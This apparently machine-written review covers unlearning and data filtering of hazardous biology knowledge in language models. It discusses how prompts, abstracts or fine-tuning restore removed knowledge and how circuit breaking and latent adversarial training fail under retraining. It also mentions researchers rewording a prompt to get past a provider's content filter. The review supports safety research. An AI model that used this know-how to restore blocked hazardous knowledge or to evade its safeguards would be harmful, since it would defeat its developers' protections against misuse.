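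*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more exact version of the axioms and theorems. Let K be the set of facts a model knows, U the facts the developer removes, and R a set of deduction rules. The developer has deeply unlearned a fact k only if k does not follow from the remaining facts, K \ U, by the rules in R. Suppose the developer deletes the fact that Ann is Carl's grandmother. If the model still knows that Ann is Beth's mother and that Beth is Carl's mother, it can deduce the deleted fact, so the unlearning is only superficial. To make it deep, the developer must also delete one of the other two facts. Finding the right facts to delete is hard in a real model. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this task as tracing a target fact back to the premises that support it, and notes that common unlearning benchmarks overlook whether a model can reconstruct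 the target from related knowledge.

Deep unlearning stops a model from deriving the fact k on its own, but the definition doesn't account for facts the user supplies. If a prompt contributes a set of facts P, the model can reason from (K \ U) ∪ P, and k may follow from this larger set even though it does not follow from K \ U. For example, if a user mentions that Beth is Carl's mother, the model can again infer who Carl's grandmother is. If the developer removed no more facts than necessary, restoring any one of them makes k derivable again, since otherwise the developer would not have needed to remove it. Minimal removal therefore preserves the model's other knowledge, but lets a user restore k by supplying a single fact. Removing more facts can make k harder to restore, but it also takes those facts away from people who wanted them for something else.

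Imperfect unlearning leaves more knowledge in a model's weights than perfect removal does, but it may also impair the model's use of text in its prompt. Shumailov and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that it can only make ununlearning worse. RMU, for example, trains a model to produce meaningless activations in response to unwanted text, and a passage that the user pastes in may trigger the same response. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes a significant part of such methods' effect to noise that appears when the model detects harmful context. A filtered model has had no such training to interfere with its reading, so it may make better use of a document about a forbidden subject than an unlearned model does, even if the unlearned model retains more knowledge of the subject. *Forget to Know, Remember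 to Use* (2025) describes this effect of unlearning on the use of supplied knowledge as largely overlooked.

### Removal, suppression and dual use

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people confuse when they expect removal to control a model's behaviour. Removal takes the influence of certain training data out of a model's parameters. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whatever the parameters contain. Pretraining data filtering is a form of removal, while RMU and output filters are forms of suppression. Neither goal guarantees the other. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excludes Disney's own artwork, but it can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse. Its training data included people's holiday photographs, some of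 which showed Mickey.

In that case the missing knowledge came back through leftover training data, but Bogen and colleagues also describe a case where it comes back through the prompt. A company retrains a model without one person's records, but the model still learns from the records of many similar people. When a user supplies the person's address and a few other public details, the model infers something about the person's health that was in neither the prompt nor the training data. The inference might be wrong, but if it is right, removing the records has not protected the person's privacy.

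The obvious remedy is to remove more knowledge, but some of it is dual-use, so removing it to prevent harm also removes its benefits. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, though making the substances takes much more than a formula. Few people would want a general-purpose model without school chemistry. Barez and colleagues add that removal can also make a model less safe, since a model without detailed knowledge of software vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them.

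Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge from different fields. They warn that a model might rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it already has. This claim is stronger than the one in *UnUnlearning*, where the user has to supply something, and Barez and colleagues present no experiment to support it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did not rebuild what they lacked, since they scored at about chance once the answer options were hidden. But those models were small, and the questions mostly asked for facts that could not be worked out by reasoning. A model that reasons better can derive more from the same knowledge, so the warning deserves more weight for stronger models.

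Bogen and colleagues also consider a user who already has a dangerous document but cannot follow parts of it. The model doesn't need to know the document's contents in advance, because it can explain those parts using general knowledge that a filter would leave in place.

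## How much does a filtered model recover when the answer is in the prompt?

A filtered model may be unable to understand a technical document, let alone explain it, because filtering removes much of the text from which the model would learn the subject's vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' comprehension by asking them the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer.

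### A thousand questions from a thousand abstracts

The passages were the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP collection, which the researchers had also used to build their filter. The filtered models should therefore have met little of this material in training. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote one question with four answer options for each abstract. O'Brien and colleagues set three conditions for the questions:

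- An expert would know the single correct answer without seeing the abstract. This keeps out questions about the details of one study, such as the size of its sample.
- A non-expert would find the question hard without the abstract, so a closed-book score reflects knowledge of the subject.
- A non-expert would find the question trivial with the abstract, so an open-book score mostly reflects reading.

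Blind guessing scores 25%. The researchers chose in advance which letter would be correct. They told Claude to keep the options about equally long and to avoid making the correct one the longest. On WMDP-Bio, scores are inflated when the longest option is the correct one.

The instructions Claude received don't fully match the three conditions. Claude was told to write a challenging question that takes deep understanding and solid background knowledge to answer, even with the paper open. That is hard to reconcile with a question that a non-expert would find trivial. The researchers don't report any check of whether the finished questions met the conditions. Some questions can probably be answered from a glance at the abstract, while others also require some knowledge of biology, but the proportions are unknown.

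### Near chance without the abstract, near the baseline with it

In a blog post on the paper, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models scored nearly at chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered baseline when given it.

The closed-book result is lower than the 34% or 35% that the same models scored on the less guessable WMDP-Bio questions, although they could see the options in both tests. The instructions about option length may have left fewer clues to the answers in the new questions, which would make them a cleaner test of knowledge.

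The scores appear only as bars in a chart, and neither the conference version nor the longer preprint gives the exact numbers in the text. As of March 2026, the project's public collection of models and data listed the trained models, the training text and the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, but not the 1,000 questions. Scores from WMDP-Bio can't substitute for the missing numbers because they come from different questions.

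One way to express such a result as a single number is the share of the gap that the passage closes:

R = (F_open − F_closed) / (B_open − F_closed)

F is the accuracy of the filtered model and B that of the baseline. R is 0 if the abstract makes no difference to the filtered model, and 1 if the filtered model does as well with it as the baseline does. To take invented numbers, suppose that the filtered model scores 28% closed-book and 80% open-book, and the baseline scores 85% open-book. Then

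R = (80 − 28) / (85 − 28) = 52 / 57 ≈ 0.91

Lucky guesses do not distort R. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores k + (1 − k)/4. Converting each score back to k multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor, so R stays at 0.91.

But R can understate the difference between the models. In the invented example, the filtered model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong with the abstract and the baseline gets 15 wrong, so the filtered model makes a third more mistakes. R also ignores the baseline's closed-book score. If the baseline had also scored 28% without the abstract, R would still be 0.91, even though the filter would have removed nothing that the test can detect. A report of R should therefore include both models' scores with and without the abstract.

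With 1,000 questions, chance alone can shift the difference between two scores of around 80% by about three percentage points either way, though probably a little less here because both models answer the same questions. A remaining gap of two points could therefore be due to chance, but a gap of five points would be hard to explain that way. Models trained on the same data can also differ slightly by chance, and the researchers trained only one model with each filter.

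The abstract's content probably explains most of the improvement, rather than the mere presence of biology in the prompt. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues gave their models several solved questions from WMDP-Bio before asking a new one. The examples helped the filtered models little, especially when the answer options were hidden, and these models still did worse than the baseline. This result fits with the knowledge being missing rather than just suppressed.

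### What the test measures

Shumailov and colleagues predicted that a model could use knowledge in its prompt that it never learned in training, and the open-book scores support this. The scores also show how much a filter leaves in place. Even the strong filter kept every document with only one blocklisted term, so the models had still seen many of these terms in ordinary text, and they had also trained on plenty of general biology. A model trained with token removal, Rathi and Radford's stricter method, would be a harder case because it never sees most of the subject's words. An open-book test of such a model would show whether a filter can remove enough vocabulary to impair reading.

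This test does not show, however, that a short hint can restore a lot of knowledge, which is the most interesting case of the prediction. Each abstract contains the answer to its question, so the user supplies everything the model needs. Researchers could test whether an abstract restores more than it states by also asking questions on the same topic that the abstract does not answer. If the filtered model improved on those too, it would be combining the abstract with what it already knows, as the model in the tiger example did.

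The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier. Claude wrote the questions while looking at the abstract, so the correct option may repeat some of the abstract's wording, and a model could pick the option that most resembles the passage without understanding either. Researchers could remove that shortcut by hiding the options, as they did for one version of WMDP-Bio, or by changing a fact in the abstract and checking whether the model's answer changes with it.

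Real searches also return irrelevant documents, but this open-book test supplies only a single passage. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) placed irrelevant documents beside the one that contained the answer and tested a family of small open models called nanochat. Accuracy fell as the number of irrelevant documents grew, and it also depended on the position of the document with the answer. A filtered model might be worse than other models at telling relevant from irrelevant biology, which a single-passage test can't measure.

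The test is harder than real use in other ways too. These models weren't trained as assistants, and such training would probably make them better at following a question and finding the answer in a passage. Size also made a large difference when Gu and colleagues gave their models questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test, along with the original passages. Three models with 561 million parameters answered at most 8% correctly, as graded by a language model, while models with 1.9 billion to 2.2 billion parameters answered 74% to 78%. Without a passage, the larger models answered only 17% to 23%. A larger filtered model might therefore make better use of a passage than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained.

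The open-book result is good evidence that a filtered model can still look up a fact stated in the prompt. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that involve combining several documents or planning a sequence of steps, because the test requires neither.

### Why a small gap remains

O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that performance may be best when a model combines knowledge in its weights with knowledge in the prompt. This could mean that the baseline remembers some answers, so it can still answer correctly when it misreads an abstract, or that it knows more of the background and so misreads fewer abstracts.

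A general loss of reading ability is a less likely cause. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, a word that people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The baseline scored 47.1%, the strongly filtered model 47.3% and the weakly filtered model 54.1%, so the cause of the gap is probably specific to biology.

The baseline's closed-book score would help show how much of the gap memory can explain. In the invented example, the filtered model misses 20 questions in 100 with the abstract, and the baseline answers 5 more correctly, a quarter of those 20. If both models read equally well, and the baseline is as likely to remember the answer to a question it misreads as to any other, it should also answer about a quarter of the 72 questions in 100 that the filtered model misses without the abstract, for a closed-book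 score of about 28 + 18 = 46%. If its actual score were only 35%, memory could account for less than half of the gap, and background knowledge would be the more likely source of the rest. The researchers already have the scores needed for this calculation.

Researchers could settle this more directly by replacing the key fact in each abstract with an invented one and asking about that. Neither model could have memorized the answer, so any remaining gap between them would have to come from how well each reads biology. If adding a short glossary to the prompt then closed the gap, the filtered model had been missing vocabulary. Glossaries are easy to find, so a vocabulary gap would give little lasting protection.

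Gu and colleagues provide some evidence that knowledge in the weights helps even when the answer is in the prompt. For each question from two standard sets, they searched all 97 million web documents that nanochat was trained on for ones that contained the answer, then had a language model check whether any of them actually answered the question. They found such a document for about two-thirds of the questions from one set and 71% from the other. This way of sorting the questions seems to have worked, because a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered no more than 1.5% of the remaining questions correctly without help.

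When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, nanochat was still more accurate on questions whose answers were in its training data. Among those questions, it also did better when the answer appeared in many training documents, although the passage reduced this advantage. Both findings fit the explanation that O'Brien and colleagues propose. But the researchers compared different questions, and those whose answers appear in none of the 97 million training documents may be harder for other reasons. The biothreat test avoids this problem by asking a filtered and an unfiltered model the same questions, so it would be better for studying the gap if its scores and questions were public.

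### Tests on other models

A limited search found no replication of the open-book experiment on another model trained on filtered data. But related studies have removed knowledge in other ways and then looked at how models use a passage in the prompt.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text to make them answer from evidence instead of memory. This training removed most of their factual recall. On SQuAD questions without the passages, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 39.7% after ordinary training. When questions came with passages, models trained on anonymised text were better calibrated. The average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.091, compared with 0.128 after ordinary training. This suggests that a model can lack most facts and still be fairly well calibrated when it answers from a passage.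 These figures do not show how accurate the answers were, so they do not give a value of R.

Unlearned models can behave very differently from filtered ones. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, researchers fine-tuned two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, on profiles of invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then applied six unlearning methods to 5% of the material. They asked the models about the removed facts with and without those facts in the prompt. In the paper's printed example, the prompt contained the reference answer itself, so the model only had to repeat or rephrase it.

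All six methods impaired the models' use of the supplied text. In the smaller model, the loss ranged from 15.5% of the original score to all of it. Models unlearned with RMU did especially badly, scoring below 0.05 when a language model graded their answers from 0 to 1. In one case, the smaller model only repeated a meaningless syllable. Since the original models scored close to 1, R for RMU is at most about 0.05. A filtered model that comes near its baseline would have an R close to 1.

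This contrast supports the suspicion that unlearning can damage a model's ability to understand text about a subject. The comparison is loose, because the TOFU experiment used different models, harmless facts and free-form answers. Still, the open-book result for filtered models doesn't apply to removal in general, because the removal method greatly affects how much a passage can restore.

The damage is also avoidable. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* added a term to the unlearning objective that penalises a model when its answers with the passage differ from the original model's. With that term, the RMU models' scores rose to 0.99 and 0.97. Across the three modified methods, scores without the passage changed by only two or three percentage points on average, so the models had mostly not regained the removed knowledge.

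The researchers wanted this outcome because they had harmless material in mind, such as personal records that a company must erase but that the person may later paste into a prompt. A developer would want the opposite for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried to achieve that by adding circuit breaking to their filtered models, which then resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt.

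## What can text in the prompt not supply?

When an abstract states the answer, a model needs to do little more than read it carefully. Learning a whole subject from a prompt is harder, because the model has to connect facts, follow unfamiliar rules and apply them to cases the text doesn't mention. Researchers have studied this with harmless subjects that models know little or nothing about, such as a rarely written language, invented animals and the legal system of a fictional country.

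### A language from one book

Kalamang is a recently documented language that hardly appears in any model's training data. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could translate between Kalamang and English with a 500-page Kalamang grammar in their prompts. This seemed to show that a model could learn a skill from a textbook in its prompt.

But the book also contains more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could take in the whole book at once. They scored translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference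 translation.

| Text in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples retrieved for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English and nearly as well for translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score rose linearly with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that. The 80,000 words of grammar seem to have helped mainly because they happened to include Kalamang words.

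The model made some use of grammar when the task was about grammar. It was best at telling real sentences from scrambled ones when the prompt combined the examples with a compact list of the language's features, such as its word order. This beat the examples alone by at most three percentage points, so the evidence that a model can learn rules from a description is weak. These results come mostly from one 2024 model, and a newer one might learn more from the explanations. Still, the results suggest that worked examples close to the task help much more than an explanation of the principles, so the user has to find text that already solves much of the task.

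### Putting the same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Aycock and colleagues also found that Gemini translated worse when fine-tuned on the example sentences than when it had the same sentences in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage of prompting extends to reasoning about facts. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing invented facts or placed the documents in its prompt, then asked questions that the documents answered only indirectly.

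One set of documents described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description. After fine-tuning on these documents, the model could almost never name a celebrity from the description. When the documents were in its prompt instead, it gave the right name nearly every time. A harder test used a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with the nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by nonsense words. A model might read that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and have to conclude that gruds are rony. Putting the text in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin. Once the researchers enriched the training text, fine-tuning did better in many of the tests.

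Context gave almost no advantage when the documents stated only which larger category a category belonged to and the model had to infer the rest. The tiger example of Shumailov and colleagues is similar, except that their model already has detailed knowledge of cats, whereas Gemini had to learn the larger category from the same documents. A short definition may therefore restore a lot when a filter has removed one concept from a familiar category, but much less when it has removed the whole category.

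The model's accuracy with the documents in its prompt also fell sharply when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is directly relevant to filtered models, whose training data contained a subject's technical terms rarely or never. Real terms are easier than nonsense because many share parts with ordinary words, so a filtered model's loss of accuracy is probably smaller than the one in this experiment.

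### Learning a rulebook and using it

Translation and logic puzzles are narrow tasks. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn new knowledge from its prompt and use it for realistic work. Experts wrote 500 contexts averaging about 10,000 tokens, including the laws of an invented country, a new programming language, product manuals and tables of experimental data. They made up the content, altered real material, or chose material so recent or obscure that models were unlikely to know it. Each context contains everything its tasks require. Without the contexts, a model solved under 1% of the 1,899 tasks.

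With the contexts provided, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did best with explicit rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. They did worst when they had to work out a pattern from data or reason inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%.

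These scores make the models look worse at learning than they are. A task has about 17 requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1, on a lower setting, met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. If it had an independent 76% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, it would solve about

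0.76¹⁷ ≈ 1%

of them, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. Another 281 tasks, or 15%, failed on a single requirement. In three-quarters of these the model had missed a local rule about such things as format, order or a prescribed label. In one example, a model that spots a gap in an event log still fails if it does not write the exact warning that the manual prescribes. Someone who only wanted to find the gap would have been satisfied.

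The ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, although GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1. Developers have also begun to train for this skill. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe one method, which uses altered versions of public documents. They warn that their scores may not match official ones exactly, because they changed the brackets in the benchmark's official marking prompt after OpenAI's content filter kept blocking it.

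CL-bench tests models that have had full general training, and it gives them the right text in an orderly form. A person who relies on a filtered model and a search tool has neither advantage.

### Finding the right text

A search has to start from some words. In the Kalamang experiment, those words came from the sentence to be translated, and 800 words of well-chosen examples produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did. Someone new to a subject may not know what to call the thing they are looking for. Vector search helps because it can match a plain description to a passage that uses technical terms, but a vague description matches many passages about equally well. An ordinary model can suggest better terms, but a filtered one may not know them. Nobody seems to have tested how well filtered models write search queries. A simple experiment would give a filtered and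 an unfiltered model the same search tool and count how often each finds the document that contains the answer.

The nearest evidence comes from models trained to keep facts in a database instead of their weights. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) asked such a model about facts that were all in its database. It gave exactly the right answer only 33% to 46% of the time, depending on the database. On a looser measure that gives credit for overlapping words, its score varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. It scored about 57% when it had to continue a sentence, 41% when it had to answer a direct question and 17% when solved examples came first. A model may therefore fail to retrieve a fact or use it correctly even when the fact is in its database. A stronger model would presumably do better, and exact matching also rejects some answers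 that a person would accept.

Search can also succeed when the best source is missing, especially when other documents imply the same fact. When Raeesi and Roed deleted a fact under all its known names, the model still gave the right answer up to 13.6% of the time, most often when the database contained related entries that pointed to it. With search switched off, the model almost never answered correctly.

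### Passages that disagree

Gu and colleagues found that irrelevant documents lower accuracy even when the right one is in the prompt. Entries that closely resemble the right one may do less harm than one would expect. Raeesi and Roed built a database with such entries, for instance one for a country's largest city that could be confused with the one for its capital, and the model was no less accurate with it than with the plain version.

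A different problem arises when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training. Some CL-bench contexts, for example, change real history or redefine scientific terms. Ignoring the context played a part in 55% of GPT-5.1's failures, and misapplying it in 62% (one answer can contain both errors). A filtered model has little knowledge of the removed subject, so it should have less trouble setting that knowledge aside, but it would also be worse at judging which of two contradictory passages is right. Without the background to recognize that a claim clashes with the rest of a field, a model has to rely on clues such as the tone of the text or the name of the journal.

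### Combining many documents

If a task needs five documents and a search finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five turn up only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The model then has to use them together. Lampinen and colleagues found that documents interfered with one another as the prompt grew, so with their largest collections they gave the model only an eighth of the texts. Models also solved fewer CL-bench tasks as the inputs got longer.

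Better search may not fix this. Zhong and colleagues tested twelve methods on CL-bench, including several that select or reorganise the text and others that have the model check its own work. None improved on giving GPT-5.1 the full context by more than one point. They explain that search retrieves passages resembling the question, but 77% of the local rules that an answer had to obey could not be guessed from the question. A passage stating such a rule looks relevant only to someone who already knows how the task works.

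When asked to list a task's requirements before answering, GPT-5.1 recovered 94% of the local rules. A procedure that used such lists and ended with a check and a repair raised its score from 22.55% to 28.14%. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how people use the models, and that part will shrink as methods improve.

Real records are also messier than the contexts in CL-bench. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion test with 405 tasks built from everyday messages, revised notes and activity logs, in which the relevant facts are scattered over time. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends the idea to charts, maps and scanned pages. It separates finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge, so researchers can see which one a model failed at.

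### Following a procedure

Models can fail at a task even when a manual tells them exactly what to do. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) compares published results with and without such help. On 114 telecom customer-service tasks, a workflow manual raised the success rate of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, from 34.2% to 51.8%. With the manual, the model solved 53% of the tasks it had never solved in four attempts without it, so lack of knowledge explained about half of those failures, and the rest persisted despite the instructions. On programming problems from scientific research, background notes written by scientists raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on individual subproblems from 26.0% to 35.4%.

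A case from CL-bench shows how a model can understand a manual and still fail to follow it. The prompt contained the documentation for a fictional drone-delivery system, and a user demanded that Gemini 3 Pro use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model correctly rejected the command and proposed a compliant sequence of steps, but it left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. Each additional step in a procedure gives a model another chance to make such an error, and a single uncaught error can spoil the result.

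Adding more examples of a procedure to the prompt does not necessarily help either. Lampinen and colleagues invented a mathematical operation, a distorted version of taking a derivative, and showed a model worked examples. With only a handful of examples, the model did better when they were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number grew, fine-tuning improved steadily while prompting stayed about level. The researchers describe this experiment as exploratory, but it suggests that examples in the prompt help a model start on a new skill quickly, and that training can keep improving the skill as more examples are added.

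### Know-how that nobody wrote down

All these benchmarks guarantee that the answer is somewhere in the text, so they cannot measure what happens when it isn't. Much practical skill is never written down. A baker knows by touch when dough is kneaded enough, and the instruction "knead until smooth" helps mainly people who have felt smooth dough before. Authors also leave out whatever they expect their readers to know already. The Kalamang grammar, for example, was written for linguists, not for people learning the language.

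Aycock and colleagues ran into this limit themselves when they tested the model's sense of grammar. They shuffled words in Kalamang sentences and assumed the results were ungrammatical, but none of them speaks Kalamang, so they could not be sure, even with the 500-page book. A speaker could have settled many of these cases immediately by ear. The researchers also found it infeasible to have proficient speakers judge the translations.

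Unfiltered models have this limit too, because their training text also lacks what nobody wrote down, so the limit is not a benefit of filtering. An unfiltered model may still have an advantage, because people write down some of their experience in scattered places such as forum posts and recipe comments. Training on thousands of these fragments could teach a model things that no single document states, and a user would struggle to collect the fragments for a prompt. Only trials in which people do the physical work can show how much this matters.

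### Two effects of scale that pull apart

Over the range of sizes that Rathi and Radford tested, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Larger models also tend to make better use of the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse at drawing some kinds of logical conclusion from documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, whereas the larger, full model did better from the prompt. In the Kalamang study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 9.7 when translating into Kalamang with the book's examples, compared with Gemini's 30.8, though the two models differ in more than size.

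Nobody appears to have measured both effects in the same set of models, so it is unknown which is stronger. Rathi and Radford measured what filtered models of several sizes had failed to learn, while O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the missing text, but only at one size. A large filtered model might read well enough to catch up from a passage or two, or the subject might be so unfamiliar to it that it can't use the passages.

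Computing R, the share of the gap that a passage closes, for filtered models of increasing size would answer the question for single passages. The models would have to be large enough to use a passage, and the smallest ones that Gu and colleagues tested could seldom answer even when given one. Only the largest models in Rathi and Radford's range would be likely to give a usable result, and those are too few to show a trend. The experiment would also have to vary how directly the text states the answer, since a larger model might need only a general textbook where a smaller one needs the answer stated explicitly.

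## Can a model be trained not to use dangerous text it is shown?

Filtering may leave a model worse at reading about a subject, but it doesn't stop the model from using text on that subject in a prompt. To prevent that, a developer has to train the model to fail on the subject even when the prompt contains the answer. Circuit breaking can do this deliberately, and RMU had roughly this effect by accident when it ruined models' ability to use profiles of invented authors.

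### Scrambling one subject

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed circuit breaking as a way to interrupt a model partway through a harmful answer. The developer needs one collection of text on the forbidden subject and another of ordinary text, and then takes four steps:

1. Keep one copy of the model unchanged, and add small trainable matrices, called adapters, to several layers of a second copy.
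2. Have both copies read the same texts, and record their activations.
3. On ordinary text, adjust the adapters to keep the second copy's activations close to the first copy's.
4. On forbidden text, adjust the adapters until the second copy's activations are orthogonal to the first copy's, which means at right angles to them.

In practice steps 3 and 4 happen together, by minimising

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h(x_forbidden), h₀(x_forbidden))) + c₂ · ‖h(x_ordinary) − h₀(x_ordinary)‖

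As in the formula for RMU, h stands for the activations of the altered model and h₀ for those of the original. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations were (3, 4), then (6, 8) would have a cosine of 1, because only the length has changed, and (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0. The maximum stops the training from pushing the two vectors past a right angle. Nearly all the weight is on c₁ at the start, and c₁ and c₂ are equal by the end, so the training first disrupts the forbidden subject and then increasingly protects everything else.

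RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, whose length the developer has to choose by trial and error. Circuit breaking only requires the activations to leave their original direction, and Zou and colleagues found that this gave a better balance between safety and general ability. In their tests on many kinds of harmful request, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 38.1% on average across plain requests and nine types of attack. Circuit breaking cut this to 3.8% and hardly changed the model's scores on two general benchmarks.

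Circuit breaking can also block the use of a pasted passage, because it acts on the activations that a subject produces, wherever the text comes from. When a filtered model is given a virology abstract, it processes the abstract like any other unfamiliar text, and its later layers can match the question to the relevant sentence. In a circuit-broken model, the abstract triggers the scrambling, so the later layers receive little they can use to connect the words with the question, even though the words are still in the prompt.

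### What latent adversarial training adds

Circuit breaking trains on the activations that the developer's own texts happen to produce. An unusual prompt might put the model into a state that the training never covered. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, address this by searching for such states during training. They treat the model as two parts, f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and g, which turns activations into output. Each round of training has two stages:

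- An adversary looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model produce an unwanted output ỹ. It minimises Loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with a limit on the size of δ.
- The developer then trains the weights to produce the wanted output y with δ still in place, by minimising Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The model thus practises behaving well when something has already pushed it towards the unwanted output. Sheshadri and colleagues combined the technique with several existing defences, including a stronger version of the method that Eldan and Russinovich used to make a model forget Harry Potter. With a summary of the series in the prompt, the original model's Familiarity score was 0.575. The stronger forgetting method lowered it to 0.116, and adding latent adversarial training lowered it further, to 0.039. Adding latent adversarial training also reduced the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

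However, familiarity counts only knowledge that was not already in the prompt, so this result shows that a summary elicits less of the knowledge remaining in the weights, but not whether the model could still answer a question from the summary. Latent adversarial training also gave only modest protection against retraining. After brief retraining to restore biology and computer-security knowledge, models without latent adversarial training recovered 74.7% of the performance they had lost to unlearning on the WMDP questions, and models with it recovered 59.9%.

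### Blocking the passage

O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, with and without latent adversarial training, and repeated the open-book test. The models now failed to answer correctly even though the abstract with the answer was still in the prompt. Such a defence aims to bring R, the share of the gap that a passage closes, down towards 0. The paper again shows the scores only in a bar chart, so R cannot be calculated exactly.

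The test may overstate how well the defence works, because its abstracts came from the WMDP collection, which researchers commonly use as the forbidden text when they train such safeguards. A passage from a textbook or a news article might resemble the training text less and cause less scrambling.

One can scramble a subject in a model that never learned it, because the model has to recognise the subject but doesn't need to know much about it. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the activations of their filtered models to tell medical words from others. These did only slightly worse than classifiers trained on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A filtered model's activations therefore still distinguish the removed subject clearly enough for a defence to act on it.

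Adding circuit breaking also made the filtered models more resistant to solved examples in the prompt and direct changes to the activations, both of which had raised their scores on multiple-choice questions. The models did about as well as before on the other tests. O'Brien and colleagues also compared the two defences separately. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower biothreat scores when the answer options were visible, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when they were hidden. Latent adversarial training made little difference overall, though it helped against some attacks through the prompt.

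### What retraining leaves of it

Circuit breaking is easy to undo, as the fine-tuning on Wikipedia text showed. This is unsurprising because its adapters make only a small change to the model and leave the original weights unchanged.

Organisations routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and one that did this with a circuit-broken model could remove the safeguard without intending to or noticing.

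No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with open-book access. For an open-weight model, circuit breaking therefore protects mainly against people who use the model without fine-tuning it. That may be most users, including those who use it through a hosting company that doesn't offer fine-tuning. But circuit breaking gives little protection against a determined person with a copy of the weights, whom weight-level safeguards are supposed to stop.

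### Newer methods and how their developers tested them

To close this gap, a defence would have to stop the model from using dangerous text it is shown and still work after the model is retrained. A search for 2026 methods that claim to do both found three that come close, but their published tests cover retraining or solved examples, not passages that contain the answer.

RepSelect comes closest, since Sondej and colleagues claim that it resists both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. With five solved questions in the prompt, the original Llama 3.1 8B answered WMDP-Bio questions correctly 51.7% of the time. The best of five older unlearning methods reduced this to 14.8%, and RepSelect reduced it to 0.1%. The methods ranked in the same order with ten examples. They also tried a retraining attack designed with knowledge of how RepSelect works, and it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning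 did.

The solved questions did not include the test questions, so the prompt could only draw out what remained in the weights. A score near zero shows that the prompt drew out very little, but a model might still copy an answer it was given. The researchers also tuned each method separately for the few-shot and fine-tuning tests, so the results don't show that any single model resists both attacks. The few-shot test covered only two models and two subjects.

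*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts earlier, training the model against medical text throughout pretraining. It removes the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the training text, but sets aside the most medical quarter of them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the documents set aside, which lowers the probability it assigns to their words. These steps train the model how to behave on medical text, which filtering alone does not do.

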